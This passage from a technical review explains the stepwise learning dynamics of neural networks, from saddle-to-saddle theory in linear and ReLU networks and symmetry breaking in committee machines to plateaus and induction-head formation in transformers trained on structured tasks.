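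Pesme and Flammarion (2023), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks*, needed almost no assumptions about the data but studied a simpler network. A diagonal linear network is a linear regression in which each coefficient is a product of two parameters, βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. Their theorem gives every saddle and every jump time in the limit where α, the size of the starting weights, goes to zero. Each coefficient has a running total of its negative gradient, with time measured in units of ln(1/α), and stays at zero while that total is between −1 and 1. When a total reaches either limit, the network jumps to the lowest loss it can reach using only the coefficients whose totals are at a limit, with each of these coefficients either zero or the same sign as its total.

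In their two-dimensional example, the correct coefficients are (−0.2, 2), but the network goes from (0, 0) to (0.2, 0), then to (0, 1.6), and only then to (−0.2, 2). Because the inputs are correlated, the first coefficient partly compensates for the second while the second is still zero, which gives the first the wrong sign. It can change sign only by returning to zero and staying there for a while again. The network can therefore lose a component as well as gain one when the loss drops.

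Fully connected networks of any depth are harder to analyze. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved only the first step. As the random starting weights shrink to zero, the training path leaves the saddle at the origin and approaches a critical point where every weight matrix has rank one. This holds with probability 1 for networks of two or three layers. For deeper networks, they could guarantee a probability of only one half, because they could not rule out that training gets stuck.

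They conjectured that the path then visits saddles of higher and higher rank until it reaches a global minimum. In one of their experiments, a four-layer network fitting a rank-three matrix had three plateaus, as the conjecture predicts. But the proof of the first step doesn't carry over to later ones, for two reasons. The random start ensures that the network leaves the origin in a typical direction, but it might approach the next saddle along an exceptional direction and escape differently as a result. Also, with more than two layers, the loss curves upwards in some directions at the next saddle, while at the origin it is flat to second order in every direction.

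### Alternating gradient flows

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, proposed a procedure that predicts the steps in two-layer networks, including some nonlinear ones. It divides the hidden neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are still tiny, and active ones, which affect the output. All neurons start dormant, and the procedure then alternates between two phases.

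The first phase corresponds to a plateau. The network's error on each example hardly changes, so each dormant neuron develops independently. Its utility U is the average product of its output and the remaining error. If r is the length of the neuron's parameter vector, then up to the learning rate

dr/dt = κ r^(κ−1) U

where U is the utility of the same vector scaled to length one, and κ is the number of small parameters multiplied together in the neuron's output. The vector's direction changes at a rate proportional to r^(κ−2). This is much faster than r itself changes, so the neuron first turns towards a useful direction and only then grows. The wait is proportional to ln(1/r₀) for κ = 2 and to 1/r₀ for κ = 3, much like the waits with two and three factors.

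The second phase begins when a neuron's length reaches one and it becomes active. The active neurons together reduce the loss until they reach a critical point, and this reduction produces the drop. Some may become dormant again on the way. The procedure then recalculates the error and returns to the first phase, where the dormant neurons keep the lengths and directions they have reached.

For diagonal networks, Kunin and colleagues proved that this procedure gives the same saddles and jump times as Pesme and Flammarion's theorem. For fully connected two-layer linear networks, they only conjectured the sequence, though it closely matched their simulations, even with correlated inputs. They had no general proof that gradient flow follows the procedure.

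Their main new application was modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by p. They encoded each number by shifting a fixed list of p values, called the template, by that number of places. The network had to output the template shifted by the sum. Its hidden neurons squared their inputs. A Fourier transform splits the template into waves of different frequencies, and the analysis predicts that the network learns these waves from strongest to weakest.

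In one run with p = 20, the template contained waves with Fourier coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5. The predicted loss levels are 6.56, 1.56, 0.31 and 0, and the network learned the waves in the predicted order. Each neuron multiplies three small parameter vectors, so weaker waves take much longer to learn. The lower bound on the wait is inversely proportional to the cube of the coefficient, so halving the coefficient makes the bound eight times as long.

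This explains less about the usual version of the task, which represents each number by a single 1 among zeros. All the Fourier coefficients of that template are equally large, so their size doesn't determine an order. The network also trained on all p² pairs of numbers, so the result doesn't show when it would generalise to unseen sums.

### Larger starts

Jacot and colleagues studied networks with hidden layers of width w, drew the starting weights with variance w^(−γ), and compared values of γ as the width increased. When γ is below 1, the network starts close to a global minimum and far from any saddle, and the plateaus disappear. When γ is 1, the plateaus remain and their length is roughly constant. When γ is above 1, the network starts near a saddle, and the plateaus grow longer with width.

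The scale of the initialization can also change what the network learns. In one experiment, a network had to fill in a 30 × 30 rank-one matrix with four-fifths of its entries missing. When the network started near a saddle, training searched low-rank solutions first. This was slower and involved plateaus, but the test error approached zero. When γ was below 1, the network found solutions of almost full rank, and its test error was about as high as that of predicting zero everywhere, or higher.

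### Starting out of alignment

The S-curves in the table assume that the network's components already point in the right directions, but at a random start they don't. Martin and colleagues showed that two-layer networks can align them during the first plateau. The directions align in a time that doesn't depend on ρ, while the components take time proportional to ln(1/ρ) to grow large enough to affect the loss. This is called silent alignment, a name from earlier work on linear networks. For the strongest k components, the squared error in direction shrinks at least as fast as a constant times e^(−2(sₖ − sₖ₊₁)t). In the example with singular values 3 and 1, the exponential factor for the strongest component is below 0.02 at t = 1, before that component's half-way time of 2.5.

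The network can therefore change internally while the loss stays flat. But the full analysis relies on whitened inputs. When inputs are correlated, the target's components no longer determine the order of learning in advance, and the order may depend on the path training takes. It is also unclear how far silent alignment extends to deeper networks. Martin and colleagues cite simulations with a single output in which the directions still aligned first, but no longer on a clearly separate timescale.

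### Noise from small batches

Gradient flow also leaves out the noise in SGD. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, calculated how much noise small batches add to each component, assuming aligned components and layers of matching size. With error-free labels and two layers, the variance added per unit of time is

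D = 8(η/b) u²(s − u)²

where b is the number of examples in a batch. The noise is small at the start, peaks at u = s/2 and vanishes once the network has learned the component. With four layers, the peak comes at 0.6s. Corlouer and colleagues concluded that the noise can predict when the network will have fully learned a feature.

However, the noise gives little warning that learning is about to begin. When the labels are error-free, their formula is equivalent at any depth to D = 2(η/b)(du/dt)², with du/dt taken from gradient flow. The noise is therefore largest when the component is growing fastest, which in a two-layer network is halfway up the S-curve. Label errors delay the peak, and large enough errors remove it.

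In simulations of a six-layer network with five singular values, SGD learned the components in the same order as full gradient descent, but more slowly. The continuous model of the noise was much less accurate about timing. In one comparison, the model learned all the components in about 30 units of time, while actual SGD took about 200. The peaks in the noise still appeared when the weights were not fully aligned or balanced. Separately, large learning rates can cause oscillations or lead to a different solution.

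### Deep nonlinear networks

Similar steps appear in nonlinear networks, but the theory covers much less of their training. *Saddle-to-saddle dynamics explains a simplicity bias across neural network architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026), cited in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026), gives a framework that covers linear, ReLU, convolutional and attention networks. The framework describes training as motion between invariant manifolds, which are sets of parameter settings that gradient flow cannot leave once it is exactly on them, and uses this to explain why the networks learn simpler solutions first.

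Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, analysed the first escape from the origin in networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They proved that along the fastest escape direction, the later layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the second singular value is at most of order ℓ^(−1/4) relative to the first, so the bound takes from layer 16 to layer 256 to halve.

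The early layers can behave differently. Bantzis and colleagues constructed a task with eight points on a circle and alternating labels, where the fastest rank-one route out of the origin has a speed of 0.414. A route with a rank-two first layer has a speed of 0.5, and wider networks were more likely to find it. They also trained a six-layer network on handwritten digits and saw two plateaus. One singular value dominated each layer after the first escape, and a second became prominent towards the end of training. This fits the idea that rank increases from saddle to saddle, but their theorems cover only the first escape.

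For smooth activation functions, Rawal and DeWeese calculated how long the first plateau lasts. If the first r layers start with small weights of size ε and the others with weights of ordinary size, the plateau's length does not depend on ε when r = 1, is proportional to ln(1/ε) when r = 2, and is proportional to ε^(−(r−2)) when r is 3 or more. The total number of layers changes only the constant factor, so the length is still proportional to ln(1/ε) in a ten-layer network with two small layers. The result requires some linear correlation between the inputs and the target, and a stronger correlation shortens the plateau.

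They also found that if the network has a single output, all the features of the target they studied begin to grow together, in fixed proportions, rather than each producing a separate step. Near the saddle the network is almost linear, so with a single output it can learn only one direction in the input. The first drop in the loss can therefore reflect partial learning of many features at once.

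Much less is known about what happens after the first escape. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, studied later saddles in deep networks where multiplying all the weights by a number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. At these saddles, some hidden neurons have incoming and outgoing weights of zero. They proved that a network starting close enough to such a saddle stays near it for a long time, while the small weights settle into a direction, as they do near the origin. In their experiments, training then moved to another saddle of the same kind. They could not prove this step, and described saddle-to-saddle dynamics throughout training, especially in deeper networks, as an open problem.

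## Symmetry breaking and the specialisation of units

Saddles also arise because the hidden units of a network are interchangeable. If two units in a layer swap all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. This permutation symmetry holds for any data, so two units with identical weights receive identical gradients. Gradient descent can never separate them, and together they compute no more than one unit could.

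Random starting weights keep the units from being identical, but training can still plateau. If every unit can reduce most of the error in the same way, the early gradients push all the units in the same direction, so they become more alike before they specialise.

### Two students and two teachers

In the teacher-student model, a fixed network (the teacher) labels random inputs, and a second network (the student) learns from the labels. Since the researcher knows the right answer, it is possible to measure how closely each student unit matches each teacher unit. Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, used this to solve the training of a soft committee machine, a two-layer network that simply adds up the outputs of its hidden units:

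output = g(J₁·ξ) + g(J₂·ξ) + …, with g(x) = erf(x/√2)

The input ξ has N independent random entries, g is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1, and only the weight vectors Jᵢ change. The teacher has the same form, with vectors Bₙ of length one at right angles to each other. The order parameters are the overlaps

Rᵢₙ = Jᵢ·Bₙ and Qᵢₖ = Jᵢ·Jₖ

R measures how well student unit i matches teacher unit n. Q gives the squared lengths of the student vectors and their similarity to one another. With two student and two teacher units, there are seven of these numbers, however large N is.

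Each example adds (η/N)δᵢξ to Jᵢ, where δᵢ is the teacher's output minus the student's, multiplied by the slope g′(Jᵢ·ξ). When N is large, a single example hardly matters and the randomness averages out. Let α be the number of examples divided by N, and write xᵢ = Jᵢ·ξ and yₙ = Bₙ·ξ. Then

dRᵢₙ/dα = η⟨δᵢyₙ⟩

dQᵢₖ/dα = η⟨δᵢxₖ⟩ + η⟨δₖxᵢ⟩ + η²⟨δᵢδₖ⟩

The angle brackets denote averages over inputs. In the first equation, a student unit moves towards a teacher unit when its error signal is correlated with that teacher unit's input. The η² term comes from the noise of single examples and is negligible at small learning rates. The x's and y's are Gaussian variables whose covariances are the overlaps, so the overlaps alone determine every average.

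From a random start, the two student units soon reach the symmetric plateau, where both have the same weight vector, J₁ = J₂ = 0.41(B₁ + B₂), halfway between the two teacher vectors. The error there is 0.0116, more than 96% lower than the 0.333 for a student that always outputs zero, but neither unit has specialised in one teacher vector.

To leave it, the units have to move apart. Suppose unit 1 gains an overlap r with the first teacher vector and loses r with the second, while unit 2 does the opposite. Swapping the two units turns r into −r without changing the error, so a small r has no first-order effect on the error. But Saad and Solla's analysis shows that r grows exponentially:

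r(α) = r₀ e^(ηα/15.2)

At a learning rate of 0.1, r takes about 350N examples to grow from 0.01 to 0.1. Over that time, the difference between a unit's two overlaps rises from 0.02 to 0.2, while the error falls by only about 11%. The error then drops quickly as each student unit specialises to one teacher unit. The sign of r₀, which depends on the seed, determines which student unit specialises to which teacher unit.

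A random start gives an r₀ of about 1/√N, where N is the number of inputs, so reaching r = 0.1 takes about 350N examples when N is 10,000 and 700N when N is a million. Saad and Solla drew their starting overlaps from values below 10⁻¹², which would be typical only with about 10²⁴ inputs. The plateaus in their plots are therefore much longer than those of a network of ordinary size.

The time spent on the plateau also depends on the network's width. When the student and teacher each have K units, the constant 15.2 becomes approximately 2πK for large K. For this model, *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning* (2021) kept the teacher fixed and found that the plateau's length grew in proportion to the number of student units, while its height stayed the same.

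Specialisation requires a nonlinear g. If g were linear, the output would depend only on the sum of the student vectors, not on how the units divided that sum. When all teacher units are equally important, the student units specialise together. When the teacher units vary in importance, the student units escape the plateau one after another, starting with those that learn the most important teacher units, much like the saddle sequences of linear networks.

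### Transitions in the amount of data

Saad and Solla's student network trains on an unlimited supply of new examples, and its plateau is a delay during training. Equilibrium theory instead describes how the dominant solutions change with the amount of data, as in Murfet's work on Bayesian transitions.

The best-known jump of this kind occurs in the binary perceptron, which has no hidden units. Each of its weights is +1 or −1, and it outputs the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. Györgyi (1990) and, separately, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990) found that a student perceptron learning from a teacher of the same kind can jump discontinuously to perfect generalisation at about 1.245 examples per weight. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) reports that exponentially many solutions exist below this threshold and that the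 teacher is the only solution above it.

A rough count shows why there is no gradual approach. Let R be the overlap between student and teacher, scaled so that R = 1 means identical weights. They disagree on a fraction ε = arccos(R)/π of inputs. If S(R) is the logarithm of the number of weight settings with overlap R, divided by N, then the average number that fit αN examples is about

exp{N[S(R) + α ln(1 − ε)]}

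Few students are near-copies of the teacher, and even those make many errors. A student with one wrong weight out of 10,000 disagrees with the teacher on 0.6% of inputs, or about 80 of 12,500 examples. Students with 15% of their weights wrong make many more errors, but there are exponentially more of them, so some fit the data by chance. They are the last to disappear from the count, at α ≈ 1.45, and their error on new inputs is still about 25%. The count gives only an upper bound on the threshold, because rare training sets with very many solutions inflate the average. With continuous weights, a student can be arbitrarily close to the teacher, and the error usually falls smoothly.

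*Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) rigorously confirmed the jump and put it at 1.249 examples per weight. It also found that approximate message passing, an efficient algorithm that repeatedly refines its estimate of each weight, reaches perfect generalisation only above 1.493. Between the two values, the data determine the answer, but no efficient method was known to find it.

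Committee machines have a similar gap, and the quantity that jumps is specialisation. Schwarze and Hertz (1993) derived first-order drops in error for both binary and continuous weights in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*. Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018) made much of this theory rigorous in *The committee machine*, though one technical assumption remained unproved. In their model, each hidden unit outputs +1 or −1, and the network outputs the sign of the sum. With two hidden units and normally distributed weights, specialisation begins continuously at about 2.04 examples per input. With many hidden units, the lowest achievable error stays near 0.28 until there are about 7.65 examples per weight, and then it jumps down. Message passing stays at 0.28 well beyond that point, and can't reach the lowest achievable error until the number of examples per weight grows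 at least in proportion to the number of hidden units.

Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr (1998), in *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, studied almost the same network as Saad and Solla, with student vectors of fixed length and a high level of training noise. They found a second-order transition for two hidden units and a first-order one for three or more. Symmetry explains the difference. Let m be a unit's overlap with its preferred teacher minus its overlap with each of the others. With two teachers, m and −m describe the same situation with the labels swapped, so the cost function contains only even powers of m. With three, a positive m means that the unit favours one teacher, and a negative m means that it avoids one. These are different states, so a cubic term can appear:

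s(m) = (r/2)m² − (c/3)m³ + (u/4)m⁴, with c and u > 0

The lowest point of this function jumps from zero to m = 2c/(3u) while r is still positive. With five hidden units, Biehl and colleagues found that the unspecialised state stopped being the best when the amount of data reached 46.6 in their units, but remained locally stable up to 62.8. However, the type of transition depends on the model's details. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) reports a continuous transition, beyond which the error curve is the same for 10 hidden units as for a million.

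Biehl and colleagues call these transitions the "counterparts" of the plateaus in training, because the same symmetry produces both. But the amount of data at which a transition occurs doesn't determine when a plateau ends. If a run uses each example only once, training time and data increase together, so its units cannot specialise before it has seen as many examples as the best possible learner would need. They may specialise much later, or never.

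### Attention to position or to meaning

An attention head can choose tokens by their position or by their content. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, used a teacher that does both:

teacher's attention = (1 − ω) × semantic part + ω × positional part

Each sentence consists of two random tokens with d components each. The target's attention has a semantic part, which depends on how the tokens line up with a hidden direction Q⋆, and a positional part, which is a fixed pattern. In the main example, this pattern has each token give weight 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to the other. The student is a single attention layer with one trainable vector Q, which serves as both query and key. Two order parameters describe what the student has learned. One, θ, is the overlap of Q with Q⋆, and the other, m, is its overlap with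 the vector that encodes position.

Cui and colleagues found two relevant minima of the training loss, a positional one with m > 0 and θ = 0, and a semantic one with θ > 0 and m = 0. The positional minimum has the lower loss when there are few examples per dimension. Above a critical number of examples per dimension, the semantic minimum has the lower loss, and the test error of the best solution drops noticeably. This switch is a first-order transition in the strict sense. The critical number generally rises with ω, because a larger ω makes the teacher more positional and its semantic part harder to detect.

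The result concerns the loss surface rather than training. Cui and colleagues reached the semantic minimum in their experiments by starting gradient descent at Q⋆, the answer itself, and the positional minimum by starting at the position vector. From random starts, gradient descent could end in either minimum or get stuck in another. The calculation therefore doesn't imply that a network learns positional attention first and switches to semantic attention later in the same run.

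Their experiments also included a simpler layer that can use only position. It did better than attention with little data, and attention overtook it only at or above the critical number of examples. An attention layer can thus be the worse choice until it has enough data to use content.

Later work has applied similar methods to training time. *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) derives conditions under which a student's attention matrix, starting with no overlap with a teacher's, first gains a substantial overlap. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studies several heads at once and comes closest to Saad and Solla's result. All the heads first align with one common direction, then later separate along a direction on which they have to differ. In this model, gradient flow cannot separate identical heads, so the difference must come from random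 initialisation or SGD noise.

The same paper conjectures that head specialisation is a true dynamical phase transition, sharp in the limit of infinite dimension after a suitable rescaling of time. The two-unit example suggests how this could happen, because the wait grows with ln N while the drop takes a fixed number of examples per input. If we divide time by ln N, the drop narrows as N increases, and the differences between random starts also shrink. At realistic sizes the logarithm is small, so the drop would still have a visible width.

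### Symmetry as a general explanation

*Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems* (Ziyin, Xu et al., 2025) proposes that symmetry underlies most stepwise learning. It defines a parameter symmetry as a transformation of the parameters that leaves the output unchanged for every input, and a symmetric state as a parameter setting that the transformation does not change. If the transformation swaps two units, the symmetric states are those in which the units are identical. The two-factor model also has a parameter symmetry, because flipping the signs of both a and b preserves their product, and the only symmetric state is the saddle at a = b = 0.

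Attention has a larger symmetry, since multiplying the query matrix by an invertible matrix and the key matrix by its inverse leaves the scores unchanged. The corresponding symmetric states have low-rank matrices. A network in a symmetric state behaves like one with fewer parameters, and gradient descent cannot leave that state without some asymmetry. Ziyin and colleagues therefore suggest that learning is "symmetry-to-symmetry", with the loss dropping whenever a symmetry breaks.

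Their main evidence about timing comes from a small teacher-student network. They counted a symmetry as broken once the squared distance between two neurons passed a threshold, and these moments coincided well with the periods of fast learning. The hypothesis predicts this, but growing weights would also push neurons past a fixed threshold while the loss falls. A stronger test would remove the symmetry and check whether the plateau disappears. Not every fast change needs a symmetry to break. In the linear attention layer that Lavie and colleagues studied, copying developed after the relevant symmetry had already broken.

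*Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (2026) emphasises explicit symmetry breaking, in which the task itself removes the symmetry. In its minimal model, each independent task constraint adds one direction of curvature to the loss, and successive constraints produce a nested order of learning.

### Trained transformers

Permutation symmetry is exact in real transformers because the heads within a layer are interchangeable, and so are the neurons. The infinite-size limit may not be a serious obstacle either. Cui and colleagues found good agreement with their theory at d = 1,000, and it improved as they increased d and the number of examples together.

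The simplified data and architecture are a bigger problem. Random inputs and equally important teacher units make every unit specialise at the same moment. Text contains patterns of very different strengths, which would spread these transitions out over training. Many attention results also assume that the sequence length stays fixed while the dimension grows, an assumption that *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) states explicitly. Language models process thousands of tokens at a time, and the plateau in Zucchet and colleagues' toy model lengthened with the sequence. The review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) defends such idealised models as useful for showing how a network's built-in preferences affect the amount of data it needs, which is a more modest use than predicting the step at which a particular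 transformer will change.

Attention heads in small trained transformers also become alike and then different, but the timing differs from that in Saad and Solla's soft committee machine, where specialisation ends the plateau and produces the drop in error. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) followed 50 runs of a model with four layers and eight heads per layer. The heads synchronised during grokking and differentiated after test accuracy had levelled off, so their differentiation cannot have caused the main improvement.

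## Plateaus and sudden drops in transformers trained on structured tasks

Researchers can most easily study what happens inside a transformer during a plateau when they already know the solution to the task. They can then compare the model's attention with the correct pattern at every checkpoint, or supply part of the solution and see whether the plateau disappears.

### Inside one plateau

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to add neighbouring numbers. Each input was a list of 16 random numbers from 1 to 16. The first output had to repeat the first input number, and every later output had to be the sum, modulo 17, of the input number at that position and the one before it. For example, an input beginning 5, 9, 14 should give 5, 14, 6. Each training step used 256 new lists, so the model could not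 succeed by memorising them.

During the plateau, the model got the first output right and most of the rest wrong. If it guessed the other 15, its accuracy would be about 12%. Models learned partial solutions to other tasks too. When adding two numbers of up to four digits, a model first learned the leading digit of the sum, which is always 0 or 1. When rearranging a list, it first produced the right items in the wrong order.

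The wrong outputs were also repetitive. After about 50 steps, roughly 80% of the outputs in the adding task matched the next one. The model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it holds for each position, had become nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction). Outputs also contained only a few distinct numbers in a related task whose correct outputs never repeated a number twice in a row, so the model was not simply imitating repetition in its data. Repetition seems easy to learn, since the loss had no noticeable plateau when the correct answer was the first number repeated 16 times.

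The hidden states became parallel just after the attention layer, possibly because a head that hasn't learned which positions to attend to collects much the same mixture of information at every position. Gopalani and Hu don't determine the cause.

They also measured the share of attention that fell on the correct positions. It rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8, and much of the early rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss barely moved. To test whether this slow rise was causing the plateau, they multiplied the attention at the correct positions by a constant throughout training. Multiplying by 10 shortened the plateau and reduced the peak similarity between hidden states to about 0.6. Multiplying by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened the plateau.

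In another test, they started a new model with the embeddings (the initial list of numbers for each token) and the query and key weights from a finished run. The remaining layers then learned quickly, without a significant plateau. Supplying only the finished embeddings, or only the finished layer that processes each position after attention, didn't help. These tests are good evidence that learning which positions to attend to was the bottleneck in this task. The main experiments used linear attention, so weak gradients from softmax can't fully explain the plateau, although it was longer with softmax.

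Gopalani and Hu found the same symptoms in language models during ordinary pretraining. They took public checkpoints from throughout the training of Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and had them answer 100 science questions. The average similarity between hidden states rose from 0.4–0.65 at the start of training to over 0.9 within a few steps, and many answers were one token repeated, such as a line break. In OLMo 2, another open model, with 7 billion parameters, the similarity fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. These results don't show that slow attention causes the symptoms in ordinary pretraining.

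### Building an induction circuit

The adding task needs only one attention pattern. Induction needs two heads in different layers to work together. Suppose a text contains "Dr Quill" and later "Dr" again, and treat each word as one token. The circuit predicts "Quill" in five steps:

1. At "Quill", a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous token, "Dr".
2. This head copies the identity of "Dr" into the hidden state for "Quill".
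3. At the second "Dr", a head in a later layer forms a query from the current token. It forms keys from the information copied in step 2 and values from the tokens themselves.
4. The query matches the key at "Quill", so the head attends there.
5. The head copies "Quill" to the output and raises its probability.

Each of the five steps helps little without the others, so they act like the factors of a product. But it isn't obvious how many separate factors they contain.

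In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then another character from one of the same two classes, whose label the model had to predict. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the model had to use the context. During the plateau, it gave equal probability to the two labels in the sequence, which made it 50% accurate. Guessing among all five possible labels would have given 20%. Accuracy then rose suddenly and eventually reached 99.99%.

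Singh and colleagues' method, called clamping, fixes some of the network's intermediate values during training, as if part of the circuit were already finished, while gradient descent learns the rest. If the loss depends on a product of three factors, it still plateaus and then drops suddenly when one factor is clamped, but it declines smoothly and exponentially when two are. The researchers applied clamping to a network with a single active head in its second layer.

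| Already in place | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five steps | Sudden change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token (step 1) | Copying by the first head, matching, copying to the output | Similar shape |
| The whole first-layer head | Matching, copying to the output | Sharper change, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying to the output | The first-layer head, matching | Short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 iterations |
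| The first-layer head and copying to the output | Matching | Closer to exponential |
| The first-layer head and matching | Copying to the output | Smooth exponential decline |

They concluded that three subcircuits interact to produce the sudden change: the first-layer head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output. Many researchers had assumed that copying was easy to learn and had concentrated on matching.

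Clamping also showed why some datasets delayed the drop. Matching took longer to learn with more classes of characters, and copying took much longer with more labels, but neither change slowed the other subcircuit. The full training curve shows a delay in both cases, but not which subcircuit was slow. Singh and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder, though their task used far fewer labels than a language model has tokens.

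*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a similar process geometrically. Its minimal model has two main parameters, the extra score that the first layer gives to the previous token and the strength of matching in the second layer. If the other weights adapt quickly, the loss is nearly flat when both parameters are close to zero and drops steeply when both are around 1.

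The full network in the character task had eight heads in its second layer, and several became induction heads. The strongest could reach about 98% accuracy alone, but so could the other seven together, because their contributions added up. Removing any one of the weaker heads had almost no effect, so this test can make a useful head look irrelevant. Each of the eight could also learn the task as the only active head in its layer, so the extra heads weren't needed for the final solution, but they made the loss drop come sooner.

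### Simpler solutions along the way

Many tasks have a crude solution that a model can find first. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which each state depends only on the one before it. Every training sequence had its own random transition probabilities, usually between two or three states, so the model had to estimate them from the sequence so far. With k states, the best estimate of the chance that state j follows state i is

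(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k)

where Nᵢ counts the earlier transitions from i and cᵢⱼ counts those that went to j. If there are two states, and state 2 followed state 1 in eight out of ten cases, the estimate is 9/12, or 0.75. If both states are equally common overall, a model that counts only single states will put it at about 0.5.

The transformers first gave every state the same probability, then used counts of single states, and finally used counts of pairs. The loss stayed near the level of the single-state strategy for a long time before it dropped and an induction head formed. A one-layer transformer never made the transition to pairs. In an extension where each state depended on the previous two, models with three heads per layer went on to a fourth stage, in which they used counts of triples.

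In the staircase tasks of Abbe and colleagues, learning an easy part made the next part easier. Edelman and colleagues found evidence that learning a simpler solution first can instead delay the next one. Transformers trained on chains in which single-state counts carried no information learned the pair strategy much faster and without the long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain. The new chains may have differed in other helpful ways, so this doesn't prove that the simpler solution caused the whole delay.

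A simplified model suggests how this could happen. The first gradient step already pushes the second layer towards matching, but it pushes the first layer towards the current token. The first layer starts to favour the previous token, which is the one it needs, only at the second step. If matching develops slowly, the model uses the single-state strategy in the meantime. The analysis also predicts that the first layer will temporarily favour tokens an odd number of places back, although only the nearest of these is useful. The real transformers showed the same pattern shortly before their loss dropped.

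### Tasks with several stages

The number of stages depends partly on how much the parts of a task differ in importance. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) used sequences in which each token depended on the previous 12, divided into three groups of four. By step 60, all three of the model's attention heads attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had its own. When the groups were equally important, the model learned one and then the other two together, in two stages instead of three. With too little training data, it never reached the later stages.

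In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) studied a problem that copying can't solve. Each of three tasks assigned its own labels to the same 64 classes of items. The model saw four labelled examples from one task and then had to label a new item, usually from a class not among the examples. Accuracy levelled off at 30–40%, then at about 75%, before reaching 100%. At first the model ignored the examples and in effect guessed the task. It then used the labels in the context without matching them to their items. Finally, the first layer joined each item to its label, and the second layer used these pairs to infer the task.

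The middle stage can look puzzling, because labels without their items seem uninformative. But they can rule out answers. Suppose there are two tasks and K classes, and each task gives every class a different label. A new item then has two candidate labels. If one of them already appears in the context, it belongs to another item and must be wrong. The chance of this is 4/(K − 1), so the expected accuracy is

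½ + 2/(K − 1)

In theory, this strategy is 79% accurate with 8 classes and 56% accurate with 32, and models restricted to it closely matched these figures. With many classes the strategy is barely better than guessing, which explains why the middle plateau disappeared when Minegishi and colleagues increased the number of classes.

Adding a second head made the accuracy curve much smoother, because the heads could develop different circuits in parallel. The attention patterns still changed abruptly.

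Some later stages are gradual, however. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained four-layer transformers on equations such as "ab = c", where the letters stood for elements of a mathematical group (a set with a rule for combining any two elements). The meanings changed with every sequence. Across different seeds and configurations, the models acquired skills in the same order:

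- They learned where the equals signs and commas go.
- They learned which letters belong to the same group. They also began to answer with one of the letters in the question, which gave about 50% accuracy when one of those letters was the identity, the element that leaves others unchanged.
- They learned to copy an answer from an earlier equation, first from an exact match and then from one with the letters in reverse order. The loss dropped sharply.
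- They gradually learned to recognise the identity and to rule out answers that earlier equations excluded.
- Last, they partly learned to combine several equations, with an accuracy of about 60% in the final model.

Todd and colleagues suggest that the two gradual skills developed together because both lower the probability of wrong answers. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) reports a similar order in language models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. The models first learned to favour a name that had already appeared twice, even when this was wrong, and only later developed heads that lowered its probability.

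### What makes a plateau longer

Besides their toy model, Zucchet and colleagues tested small transformers on a recall task, in which the model reads a list of key-value pairs and then has to give the value for one key. Learning time was proportional to

(vocabulary size)^0.79 × (number of pairs)^2.25

Doubling the vocabulary therefore multiplied the time by 1.7, and doubling the number of pairs multiplied it by 4.8. The number of pairs may have such a large effect because the circuit needs two attention patterns, each of which is harder to find in a longer sequence. The two patterns formed at the same time, so there was only one drop.

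Repetition made learning faster. If the relevant token appears B times in a sequence, even uniform attention gives it B times as much weight, and the toy model's plateau is B times shorter. Repetition can also occur across sequences, as when the relevant token is the same fixed token with probability p and random otherwise. The model first learns the right output for the fixed token. In doing so it learns where to attend, which speeds up learning for all the other tokens. The plateau shortens by a factor of √(p²d + (1 − p)²), where d is the dimension. With d = 64 and p = 0.5, this factor is about 4.

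In the recall task, repetition within a sequence made learning up to four times faster, and repetition across sequences up to twice as fast. But with too much repetition, the models learned shortcuts that failed on sequences without repetition, such as choosing the most frequent value.

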